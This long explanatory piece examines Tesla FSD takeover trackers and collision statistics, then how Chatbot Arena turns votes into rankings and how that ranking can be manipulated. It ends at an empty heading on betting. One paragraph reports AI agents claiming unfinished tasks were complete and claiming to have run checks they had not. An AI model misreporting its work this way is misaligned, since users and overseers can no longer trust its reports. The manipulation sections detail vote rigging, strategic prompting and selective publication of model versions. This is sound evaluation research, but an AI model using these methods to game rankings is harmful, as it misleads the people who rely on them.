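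Tesla has also given drivers a reason not to take over by adding a counter, in version 14.3.3, of the miles a car has driven since the last human intervention. In August 2026, InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak* covered David Moss, a driver who had reached 25,000 miles. One of his videos shows the car driving over a large pothole and past a do-not-enter sign. Critics fear that drivers will let such mistakes go to protect a streak. Some drivers have found ways to regain control without ending the streak, such as pressing the park button while moving.

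Whether a takeover counts as critical also depends on the driver. In version 14, Tesla had its own menu for drivers to report why they had taken over, which stayed on screen until they answered. According to Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026), many owners were so irritated that they chose "Critical" every time. Labels can therefore be uninformative when drivers only want to dismiss the question. These answers went to Tesla, not to Martinez, whose volunteers have chosen to log their drives and may take more care.

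### The jump with version 14.1

In January 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, praised as "exponential improvement" a rise in the tracker's highway figure from 85 to 724 miles per critical takeover. Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving* that the figure for city driving was only 40. The new version had about 8,000 logged miles at the time, so its highway figure was based on at most 11 critical takeovers. When the mileage had almost doubled, Electrek found that the highway figure had dropped to 624.

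A much larger jump followed when version 14.1 reached a small group of early-access drivers in late 2025. These figures come from an analysis on Dominik Roth's blog, with the share of drives that included a critical takeover worked out from its percentages:

| Version | Miles per critical takeover | City miles only | Drives with a critical takeover | Drives with no takeover of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
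| 13.2 | 444 | 217 | 3.5% | 80.2% |
| 14.1 | 9,263 | 4,109 | 0.2% | 84.1% |
| 14.2 | 1,642 | 696 | 1.1% | 83.1% |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 853 | 1.0% | 64.5% |

The figure rose about twentyfold with version 14.1, then fell by more than four fifths with 14.2, which Tesla offered to about 1.5 million cars with a 30-day free trial. According to the analysis, the peak came from sparse data, and the software did not get worse between the two versions. The analysis has no byline, but its published code refers to a folder named "claude", which suggests that Anthropic's AI model Claude did at least some of the work.

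The conclusion may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. According to the analysis, the share of drives without a critical takeover "barely moved", falling only from 99.8 to 98.9 per cent. But the share with a critical takeover therefore rose from 0.2 to 1.1 per cent, more than fivefold, which matches the fall in miles per takeover.

The analysis also describes the margin of error for version 14.1 as extremely wide, but the range in its code is only 9,138 to 9,388 miles. If takeovers occur independently, a range that narrow would require about 21,000 critical takeovers and almost 200 million miles. The analysis found data for only 387 drivers, so this range cannot be a real margin of error.

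Suppose version 14.1 was really no better than 14.2, with one critical takeover every 1,642 miles. If 14.1's figure of 9,263 miles came from a single takeover, drivers would have such a good record by luck about 2 per cent of the time. If it came from two takeovers in twice as many miles, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. Sparse data alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference, unless the figure was based on almost no data.

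A more plausible explanation is that different people were driving, in different places. Inexperienced trial users are rejected as the cause of the lower figure in the analysis, because leaving out drivers with under 50 miles made little difference. But a trial user could pass 50 miles in a weekend, so this filter could have missed some of them. The filter did matter for version 14.1, where it cut the share of drives with a critical takeover from 0.6 to 0.2 per cent.

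The analysis also followed 17 drivers from version 13 to version 14, and results for 12 of them improved or held steady. The per-driver data separated only major versions, so they can't be used to check whether the fall from 14.1 to 14.2 also appears when the same drivers are compared, and version 14.2 may have been worse.

### When drivers come and go

The headline figure can change a lot even if every driver's own rate stays the same. Suppose 20 ordinary drivers each log 500 miles and one critical takeover a month. High-mileage drivers, who drive mostly on highways, each log 5,000 miles and one critical takeover a month. Two high-mileage drivers take part in the first month, six in the second and none in the third.

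| Month | Total miles | Critical takeovers | Pooled figure | Every driver weighted equally | Only the 20 regular drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20,000 | 22 | 909 | 545 | 500 |
| Second | 40,000 | 26 | 1,538 | 631 | 500 |
| Third | 10,000 | 20 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The pooled figure rises by 69 per cent and then falls by two thirds, so someone watching it would suspect a very good update followed by a very bad one. Real drivers can have this much influence. Moss drove 10,000 consecutive miles on FSD in 2025, according to SlashGear's *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved*. Adding one such driver to the pool for version 13.2.9 would have raised its figure from 342 to about 427.

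The fifth column weights drivers equally by averaging their takeovers per 1,000 miles and converting the result back into miles per takeover. This stops a few people from dominating the figure, but it still changes when the mix of drivers changes. A driver with 50 miles also gets the same weight as one with 5,000, so the figure is noisy unless there is a minimum mileage. Martinez could instead give each group of drivers and each type of road a fixed share of the total.

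A fixed panel, in the last column, removes the effect completely by comparing only people who reported in every period. But the panel may be small, as in Roth's comparison, which had 17 drivers. It also treated drivers with no critical takeovers on a version as missing data, which left out some of the best records. A panel should keep their miles and count their takeovers as zero. Even then, its members may grow more confident over time, so a panel cannot separate improvements in the software from drivers' growing trust in it.

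Some methods for pooling judgements weight people by their accuracy, but it is hard to weight drivers this way because usually only one driver witnesses each takeover. The tracker matches problems of the same type reported within 110 metres of each other to estimate which ones Tesla has fixed. Martinez could also use these matches as a rough check on drivers who report problems that nobody else encounters.

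### Reasons to report, and to shade the truth

Drivers log their trips voluntarily and tend to be experienced, enthusiastic users in North America. Martinez publicly recognises the top contributors each week, which rewards people for logging a lot but doesn't encourage them to log accurately.

Some of the people reporting may care about the result. An owner who holds Tesla shares gains from a high figure, and a critic of the company gains from a low one. Electrek says that Tesla fans and shareholders often dismiss the data, even though Musk has shared it approvingly. Martinez told Hetzner that Tesla should never have launched its robotaxi service in Austin, even with ten cars. Such views can affect the data even when everyone reports honestly, because after the same late braking, one driver may log a safety problem and another a lack of courtesy.

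The tracker's definitions include no step for checking whether a takeover was necessary or even happened. The figure for version 13.2.9 is based on 117 critical takeovers in 40,000 miles, so adding 117 false reports would have halved it. At 1,950 miles per takeover, the same distance would include only about 20, and 20 false reports would be enough. As the software improves, fewer false reports are needed to make it look bad. Making it look good takes more effort, since doubling the figure would require another 40,000 miles, real or invented, without a critical takeover.

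### Tesla's own figures

Tesla publishes collision rates, which are much harder to bend with a few false reports. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) gives the figures from the company's October 2026 report, which covers 12 months in North America:

| Type of driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| FSD engaged | 6,006,200 |
| Tesla driven manually with active safety features | 2,031,221 |
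| Average US driver | 660,164 |

Tesla advertises FSD as nine times safer than a human, based on comparing the first and last rows. Koopman (2025) objects in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the average American car is over 12 years old and often lacks modern safety features. Comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas is fairer and reduces the advantage to about three times. Even that may overstate FSD's safety, because drivers choose when to switch it on and probably do so on easier trips.

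Tesla concedes part of this in *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators. It separates collisions by type of road but cannot control for weather, traffic, time of day or driving complexity, and it says the results are not causal estimates. In 2025 the rate of major collisions with FSD was 69 per cent lower than in manually driven Teslas on main non-highway roads, but 40 per cent lower on local streets. A single overall figure hides that difference and, like the tracker's, changes with the mix of roads. In the critical newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) notes that non-highway driving rose from 36 to 42 per cent of FSD miles between Tesla's reports of November 2025 and October 2026.

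No independent body has audited Tesla's figures. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was active in the five seconds before impact, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. Koopman adds that Tesla withholds data outsiders need to check its analysis, and that the most violent crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them.

The larger difference from the tracker is that collision rates with FSD engaged describe the software and a supervising driver together, and leave out the crashes that the driver prevented. They can help show whether that combination is safe, but not whether the car could drive alone. Takeovers are closer to a measure of the software itself, though they depend on the driver's judgement. Dividing 6,006,200 by 1,950 gives about 3,100 critical takeovers for each major collision, but this doesn't show how many of those takeovers prevented one.

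The tracker is most useful for testing claims that Tesla makes without giving the underlying numbers. Tesla said that version 13 would go five to six times as far between necessary interventions as version 12.5. After drivers had logged about 15,000 miles on version 13, the tracker's figure had risen from 183 miles to 489, or 2.7 times as far. This estimate is based on only about 31 takeovers, so allowing for chance, the true improvement could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 3.9 times, which is still less than five. A different mix of drivers could also have affected the result in either direction.

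In November 2026 Tesla claimed that version 15 had improved the rate of critical interventions 25-fold, without defining a critical intervention or giving the baseline. If the baseline was the tracker's 1,950 miles between critical interventions, the new figure should be almost 49,000. Drivers would then expect about one critical intervention in 40,000 miles, compared with about 20 if nothing had improved. A tenfold improvement would produce about two, so 40,000 miles is enough to distinguish a 25-fold improvement from none, but not from a tenfold one. Tesla started with early-access drivers, as it did with version 14.1. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), it has also made driver monitoring less strict in the faster driving modes, which could reduce takeovers even if the car drives no better.

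## Chatbot Arena: how votes become a ranking of models

The figures on the Tesla tracker depend partly on who is driving and how much they already trust the car. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by public vote, avoids part of that problem by hiding which models people are judging. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023, then later renamed it LMArena and turned it into a company, which is now called Arena.

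A visitor types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can vote for the better answer, call it a tie or mark both as bad. Visitors can also chat with models they choose by name, but LMArena doesn't count votes from those chats in the ranking because the models are not anonymous.

In June 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million votes in total. It is a private company, valued at $3.1 billion in an October 2026 venture capital investment led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Voters use the platform for free and are not paid. The company earns its income by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. The developers it works with include OpenAI, Google and xAI (LMArena, 2026), so it ranks the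 models of companies it does business with.

### From votes to scores

Arena adopted the Bradley–Terry model in December 2023, according to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). This statistical model gives each competitor one strength score, θ, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ(A) − θ(B))))

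A computer searches for the scores that make the votes people actually cast as probable as possible. Arena then displays them on a scale like that of Elo, the chess rating system, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−lead/400))

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so A's lead is 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. If B beats C by the same margin, C is about 140 points below A, and the formula predicts that A would beat C in 69 per cent of votes, even if nobody has compared them. The site can therefore use one scale to rank models that have seldom been compared directly.

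Small leads mean very little. A model 10 points ahead of its rival should win about 51.4 per cent of votes between them, and one 100 points ahead should win 64 per cent. It would take about 4,600 votes between two models to distinguish a 10-point lead from a tie with 95 per cent confidence, if there were no other evidence.

The basic formula doesn't account for ties. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, explain that Arena counts each win or loss twice and each tie as one win and one loss. A record of 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties therefore becomes 120 wins and 80 losses, again a lead of 70 points. But the calculation uses only wins, losses and ties, so it can't record that both answers were bad.

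The zero point of the scale is also arbitrary. Arena set it by giving one model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a fixed score of 1,114. If every model became worse by the same amount, all the scores would stay the same. A score of 1,400 therefore doesn't estimate a model's reliability, and comparing it with a user's trust can't show whether that user trusts the model too much.

The ranking also depends on how many comparisons each model has. LMArena shows new and highly rated models more often, so that new entries get a score quickly and visitors see good answers. But Michigan Engineering describes research in which Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons. The researchers fitted several ranking systems to part of the data and checked the results against votes they had held back. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, was the most consistent, especially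 when some models had many more comparisons than others.

### A mixed crowd and a third model

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all voters share one scale of quality. Real voters disagree systematically because they prefer different answer lengths or write in different languages. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work showing that fitting the model to such a crowd amounts to a Borda count. In a Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate scores one point each time a voter places another candidate below it.

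When the scores best fit the votes, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair has met equally often, a model with a higher score also has more predicted wins, so ranking models by score gives the same order as ranking them by total wins. In a mixed crowd, a model wins when the voter who happens to judge the pair prefers it to its opponent. Over many votes, its total wins are therefore proportional to the average number of models that voters rank below it, which is its Borda score.

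A Borda count can reverse the order of two candidates when a third one enters. Suppose 55 of 100 voters prefer model B to model A. With only these two on the site, B leads by 35 points. Then model C arrives. The 55 voters who like B best rank the models B, A, C, and the other 45 rank them A, C, B. If all 100 voters judge every pair, the results are as follows:

| Model | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins | Score relative to B |
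|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 45 | 100 | 145 | +92 |
| B | 55 | – | 55 | 110 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 45 | – | 45 | −172 |

A now leads B by 92 points, although nobody has changed their mind about either model. B ranks second even though it beats both of its rivals head to head. The fitted scores predict that A will win 63 per cent of votes against B, but it wins 45 per cent.

No voter puts A last, while 45 put B last, so an office that has to choose one chatbot for everybody might reasonably prefer A. But the order of A and B then depends on which other models are on the site. Developers decide what to submit, and Arena retires models that are no longer publicly available. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that removing an influential competitor could reorder much of a ranking. A developer could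 also exploit this dependence on other models by entering near-copies of existing ones.

### Preference and trust

An Arena vote records which of two answers a voter preferred, not whether they trust the model that wrote it. A voter may prefer an answer without being willing to rely on it, and one good answer is little evidence of how the model will do on the next prompt. Since the models are anonymous, voters also can't use the vote to express trust in either of them. The advantage of anonymity is that a model's reputation can't easily sway voters, and they can't simply follow the crowd's earlier verdict on a model they don't recognise.

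Chiang, Zheng and colleagues presented the site in the 2024 paper *Chatbot Arena* and named human satisfaction as the ultimate measure. The founders did not set out to measure trust. Satisfaction and reliability go together when users can easily see whether an answer is right, but they can diverge when checking takes effort.

Suppose an accurate model is right 90 per cent of the time and a polished one 70 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. Voters check one in five pairs of answers. If they find that only one answer is right, they vote for it. In all other cases they go by appearance and choose the polished model's answer 60 per cent of the time. The polished model then wins about 57 per cent of votes and leads by 51 rating points, despite making three times as many mistakes. Voters would have to check about three quarters of all pairs for the two models to tie.

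### Correcting for style

LMArena's answer to part of this problem is style control, a statistical correction for features such as length and formatting. It is one of the examples that accompany LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the company's open-source ranking code. The usual way to make such a correction is to add a term to the Bradley–Terry formula, shown here for length:

log-odds that A beats B = θ(A) − θ(B) + β × (length of A's answer − length of B's answer)

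Formatting features, such as headings and lists, get similar terms. The computer estimates β and the strength scores together from the votes. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, β is positive, and models that write long answers get less credit for their wins. The corrected scores estimate how often each model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

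For example, suppose A beats B in 60 per cent of votes, a lead of 70 points, and A's answers are usually longer. If that difference in length would give the model with longer answers 57 per cent of votes against an equally strong model, it accounts for 49 of the points. A's corrected lead is 21 points, so it would win about 53 per cent of votes if the answers were equally long.

This works only if each model's answers vary in style. If A always wrote exactly 200 words more than B, the calculation could not separate a preference for A from a preference for 200 extra words. The calculation may also correct too much, since some answers are longer because they include something useful that the others left out.

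Even a perfect correction for style does not make voters check facts. In the example of the accurate and polished models, such a correction would put the accurate model ahead, but with only 52 per cent of votes and a lead of 14 points. Readers could easily think the two models were nearly equal, although the accurate one is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the polished one 30 per cent.

### Do voters prefer correct answers?

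Surge AI, a competitor of Arena, argues that voters skim two answers for a couple of seconds and reward length, bold text and emojis. It gives two examples of wrong answers that won. One claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has almost twice the area. The other misplaced a line in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge also points to a version of Meta's Llama 4 that Arena described, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), as "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

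Surge examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. The post presents this as "52% wrong", but many prompts have no single right answer, so a disagreement is not necessarily a factual error. Surge does not explain how it selected the votes or judged the answers. If it had picked winners by tossing a coin, it would have disagreed with about half of the votes, or more if some were ties. Taken at face value, the figure means that the voters' choices were almost unrelated to Surge's own. That would be a serious problem if Surge's judgements were reliable, but the post's only evidence that they were is the two examples.

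LMArena argues that not paying voters is a strength, because people vote on their own prompts out of interest and include experts whom labelling companies could not hire. It also says that around 70 per cent of prompts each month are new, which makes it hard for developers to prepare for them. Someone who asks about their own code may notice a mistake that a hired rater would miss. But people often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and interest in the subject doesn't help them recognise a false answer.

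In July 2026 Arena conceded part of the criticism, acknowledging that checking facts is slow and that votes may not always reflect whether an answer is correct. It introduced a ranking for text and search that combines human preference with factuality. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines factuality as whether credible online sources support a claim. Users have to switch this ranking on, and the default still has no fact-checking. Because the new score is a weighted combination, a popular style can still make up for some false claims.

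Arena uses a different method for AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps, such as writing and testing a program. It assigns a model to each session at random and compares the average results, without asking anyone to choose between two answers. When Arena launched this ranking, it averaged five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
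- whether the agent managed to follow the user's corrections
- how quickly it recovered from failed commands
- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist

Some of these signals reflect reliability better than a vote does, because the user may have run the program or opened the finished document before approving it. The last two don't depend on the user's opinion. However, Arena found that agents sometimes presented a task as complete when they had left part of it undone. In October 2026, after comparing 27 models across 90,000 sessions, Arena reported that even leading models sometimes claimed to have run checks that they hadn't. A user who believes such a claim may well mark the task as a success.

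### How secure first place is

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes someone would have to remove to change the ranking. Testing every combination of votes would take far too long, so their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models. It then removes the most influential votes and recalculates the scores to confirm the result. On Chatbot Arena data, removing 0.003 per cent of votes, or three in every 100,000, was enough to change the top-ranked model.

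Oyarhoseini and colleagues ran similar tests and also looked at reversing votes. These are the smallest numbers of changes they found that would produce a new leader:

| Data | Votes or games | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 5 (0.01%) | 3 (0.01%) |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 6 (0.01%) |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,849 | 50 (0.17%) | 25 (0.08%) |
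| WebDev Arena (building websites) | 10,501 | 179 (1.70%) | 12 (0.11%) |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 46 (1.37%) |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 24 (0.02%) | 15 (0.01%) |

These are worst cases, in which the researchers chose the votes that mattered most. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed votes at random, the ranking barely changed. First place in the basketball row was almost as fragile, even though game results don't depend on people's hasty judgements. A close race is enough to make first place fragile. If A leads B by 5,005 votes to 4,995, removing 11 of A's wins puts B ahead. Chance alone typically shifts a count of that size by about 50 votes, so a lead of ten is not good evidence that A is better.

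Neighbouring models can have almost equal scores. In an example ranking that LMArena published with Arena-Rank, OpenAI's o3 scores 1,079, with a margin of error from 1,073 to 1,086. A version of ChatGPT-4o is directly below it at 1,078, with a margin from 1,071 to 1,085. This difference means that o3 would win about 50.2 per cent of votes between the two. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues counted a change of places only if it exceeded the margins of error, they needed about 13 times as many altered votes on average than when they counted any change. Treating the top few models as a group is therefore safer than treating the first one as the winner.

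MT-Bench, in which experts compared answers to carefully prepared questions, had a much steadier ranking. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the questions probably explain this. Their explanation is plausible, but the data sets also differ in how far apart their leading models are, and a wide gap makes any ranking harder to overturn. WebDev Arena relies on public votes, and changing its leader took more removals than changing MT-Bench's, though far fewer reversals. Huang and colleagues also found that rankings from human crowds were neither more nor less fragile overall than rankings from AI judges. A stable ranking can still be wrong if the raters share a mistake.

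### Lotteries in place of rankings

Some researchers would replace the single ranking with a maximal lottery, which assigns each model a probability. The probabilities are chosen so that a model drawn at random according to them wins, on average, at least half of its votes against any other model. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn studied the idea in 1984. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI models and propose a new version that accounts for disagreement between groups.

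If one model beats every other head to head, a maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1. In the example with models A, B and C, the lottery would choose B with or without C. If three models beat one another by equal margins in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, each gets a probability of one third. Adding an exact copy of a model only divides that model's probability between the copies, whereas in a Bradley–Terry ranking it can change the order of the other models.

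The ordinary version can still hide disagreement. Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with three models and two groups of users:

| Share of votes won | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 against Model 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 2 against Model 3 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 1 against Model 3 | 80% | 20% |

If slightly more than half of the votes come from English speakers, Model 1 beats both rivals in the pooled data and gets a probability of 1. Readers can't tell from that result that Spanish speakers prefer Model 3 to Model 1 by four to one. A small drop in the English speakers' share, to slightly less than half, changes the lottery to almost equal chances for Models 1 and 3.

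The version that Khalaf and colleagues propose, called a robust lottery, makes the worst result in any group as good as possible. In this example it gives Model 1 a probability of two thirds and Model 2 one third. Against Model 3, Spanish speakers would choose the lottery's model 40 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for Model 1 alone. The lottery does less well than Model 1 among English speakers, winning 40 per cent of their votes against Model 1, compared with 50 per cent for Model 1 against itself.

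Khalaf and colleagues found the same pattern in LMArena data when they grouped votes by the language of the prompt. The ordinary lottery gave all its probability to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread it over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes the researchers had held back, the robust lottery improved results for the groups with the worst results and slightly lowered them for those with the best.

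Besides that trade-off, a robust lottery is harder to use than a ranking because it produces a set of good models with probabilities attached. Someone also has to decide which groups matter. Language was the only identifier in the LMArena data, so it would not reveal disagreements between, say, doctors and patients. The lottery is most useful to an organisation choosing a few models for a varied population. A Spanish speaker choosing a chatbot would learn more from a separate ranking based on votes on Spanish prompts, provided there were enough votes.

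## Chatbot Arena: how the ranking can be manipulated

Neighbouring models on Chatbot Arena often have almost equal scores, so a small amount of manipulation can change their order. A high rank can bring a developer publicity, customers and investment, and people who bet on the ranking also have a reason to manipulate it. Voters can do so by voting dishonestly or choosing their prompts carefully, and developers can do so through the models they submit. Most of the evidence comes from simulations on past votes, because the researchers did not want to corrupt the live ranking. It is good evidence of what an attacker could do, but not of how often anyone has done it.

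### Voters who favour one model

Chatbot Arena hides the models' names, so a dishonest voter first has to work out which model wrote which answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) could identify the model more than 95 per cent of the time. Using an offline copy of the site, they found that an attacker who always voted for or against one model could change the ranking with roughly a thousand votes.

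That count includes only votes on the target's own answers. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, note that the site had over 190 models, so each appeared on average in only about 1 per cent of battles, the site's term for comparisons. They estimate that gaining one place this way takes more than 10,000 battles in total for a low-ranked model and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one.

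Some models appear far more often than average. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34 per cent of a day's battles. Suppose a model has won half of 10,000 votes against equally strong opponents. It needs about 330 extra wins to gain 11 points. If it appears in 1 per cent of battles, an attacker has to go through about 33,000 battles to cast those votes, but at 34 per cent fewer than 1,000 are enough. A model's ranking is easiest to manipulate just after launch, because the site shows new models more often and they have few existing votes to outweigh.

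Min and colleagues made manipulation more efficient by using every battle, including those between two other models. These votes affect the target because the Bradley–Terry model fits all the scores together. Suppose models T and X have split 100 votes evenly, X and R have done the same, and T and R have never been compared. All three have the same score. Ten more votes for X over R make their record 60 to 50 and put X 32 points ahead of R. T stays level with X, so T also moves 32 points ahead of R, although none of the new votes involved T. On the real site, each model has many opponents, so a single vote has a much smaller effect, but it can still help or harm models that were not in the battle.

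Min and colleagues tested vote rigging on about 1.7 million historical votes for 129 models and found that hundreds of rigged votes could improve a model's position. In one simulation, rigging raised Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model, by 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes raised it by only one.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed even fewer votes, changing the leader in a set of 57,477 by adding nine well-chosen ones. But they could choose which two models to compare, whereas on Chatbot Arena the operators decide. If the site paired the 64 models in that data set evenly at random, a given pair would come up on average once in 2,016 battles, so collecting nine votes on one pair would take about 18,000 battles. Three of their other data sets, including the votes on website building and on questions about images, kept the same leader even after they added 5 per cent more votes.

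### Chosen prompts and helpful rivals

Fleisig and colleagues simulated a wider range of attacks on a public data set of just over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models, with as many as 10,000 added votes. In "strategic voting", the attacker votes for the target whenever it appears and otherwise for the weaker of the two models, to lower stronger competitors' rankings. Gains of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 votes. The main results assume that the attacker can identify the models, which the researchers found harder for closed models than for those anyone can download.

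In strategic prompting, the attacker picks a subject or language where the target model does unusually well, then votes honestly for the better answer, without needing to identify the models. Suppose a model wins half of its battles overall but 80 per cent of those in Hungarian. If Hungarian's share of its battles rises from almost zero to a tenth, it will win 53 per cent overall and gain about 21 points. In the simulations, Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th place through Hungarian prompts, and a small Llama 3.1 model from 38th to 23rd through Croatian ones. As few as 500 extra prompts could change a model's place.

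In strategic nomination, people who can submit models add ones that lose more often to the model they want to promote than to its rivals. This works because the ranking behaves like a Borda count. The tactic is strongest when the added models also beat the rivals, but it can work when they don't. Suppose B beats A in 60 of 100 votes, and a third model, C, loses to A in 80 of 100 votes and to B in 72. If every pair meets equally often, each copy of C gives A eight more wins than it gives B. Three copies give A 24 more wins, which outweighs B's 20-win lead in their own battles and moves A ahead.

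| Method | Who acts | Most that the researchers added | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | Voters | 10,000 votes | 15 to 20 places |
| Strategic prompting | Voters | 10,000 prompts | 15 places |
| Strategic nomination | Developers | 10 copies of a model | 15 places |
| Nomination, then prompting | Both | 10 copies and 10,000 prompts | 45 places |

The 20-place rise came from a slower form of strategic voting that recalculates the scores for every vote. These figures are maximums, and most nominations raised the target by only one to seven places. Combining nomination with prompting, without strategic voting, raised one model by 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten.

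The number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the number already in the ranking. Arena's main text ranking has over five million votes, so adding 10 per cent would take at least 500,000, compared with 10,000 in the simulation. Its code and search rankings are closer in size to the simulated one and therefore easier to manipulate. The gaps between models' scores also matter a great deal, because a model just below a tight group of competitors can gain several places from a small rise in score. This helps to explain why Min and colleagues needed only hundreds of votes in a much larger data set.

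Nomination effects can also arise without deliberate manipulation. When Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time, the remaining models moved by up to four places relative to one another. Only some of these changes were larger than those from deleting the same number of votes at random.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Developers can also gain from chance. Suppose a developer submits several equally good versions of a model. Each version's measured score differs from its true score by a random error, so the highest score is probably too high. If the developer publishes that version and withdraws the rest, the published score will on average overstate the model's quality.

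For two versions whose errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected excess is σ/√π. A margin of error of about 20 points either way, typical of a recently added model, corresponds to a σ of about 10. The expected excess then grows as follows:

| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
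| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Going from one version to ten therefore adds 15 points, and going from ten to 50 adds only seven more. Even 15 points can move a model up several places where scores are close.

Singh and colleagues investigated how often this could happen by combining records of two million battles involving 243 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI developer with its own models on the site. They found 27 private versions from Meta on the main site in March 2025, just before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March. They found none from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test this way.

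For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores did not differ meaningfully. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can publish only the higher score benefits from such random differences.

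The two sides disagree more sharply about how much a developer can gain. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. If scores are normally distributed, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. This mismatch supports LMArena's objection that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily.

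LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The method behind the table above gives a similar figure, about 14 points, if each version gets 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents. If the old votes still count, half of this excess would remain after another 3,000 votes, although LMArena said it disappears as new votes come in.

In practice a developer's versions differ in quality. Singh and colleagues tested two versions of a larger Aya Vision model, each better on different benchmarks. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, a bigger difference than chance would usually produce. LMArena sees no harm in such testing, since it thinks a good test should help developers find their best model. But the best model on Arena is the one its voters prefer, which need not be the most reliable. The version on the leaderboard may also differ from the one the public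 gets, as happened with Meta's customised Llama 4.

Singh and colleagues also objected that large developers receive much more of the site's data, with OpenAI's models getting an estimated 20.4 per cent and Google's 19.2 per cent. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test of Arena-style questions, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena pointed out that this test has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore supports the idea that Arena data helps with Arena-style questions, but can't show how much a model would gain on the live site.

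The other objection was that the site had quietly stopped showing 205 models while listing only 47 as retired. LMArena said that 40.9 per cent of the data goes to open models, and attributed a figure of 8.8 per cent to its critics. The published paper gives 8.9 per cent for fully open-source models and 29.7 per cent for models whose weights are public. Together these make 38.6 per cent, close to LMArena's figure.

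Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every result permanently and to limit how many private versions a developer could test at once, for example to three. LMArena rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. It announced three changes:

- its policy would say explicitly that all developers may test several versions before release
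- it would mark which models it had retired
- if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the score would count as provisional until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes

None of these stops a developer from withdrawing a poor score. The third adds a warning about inflated scores but keeps the old votes in the calculation. If LMArena ignored all votes cast before the developer chose a version, lucky early votes would no longer inflate the score, and developers could still test as many versions as they liked.

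### Betting on the leaderboard

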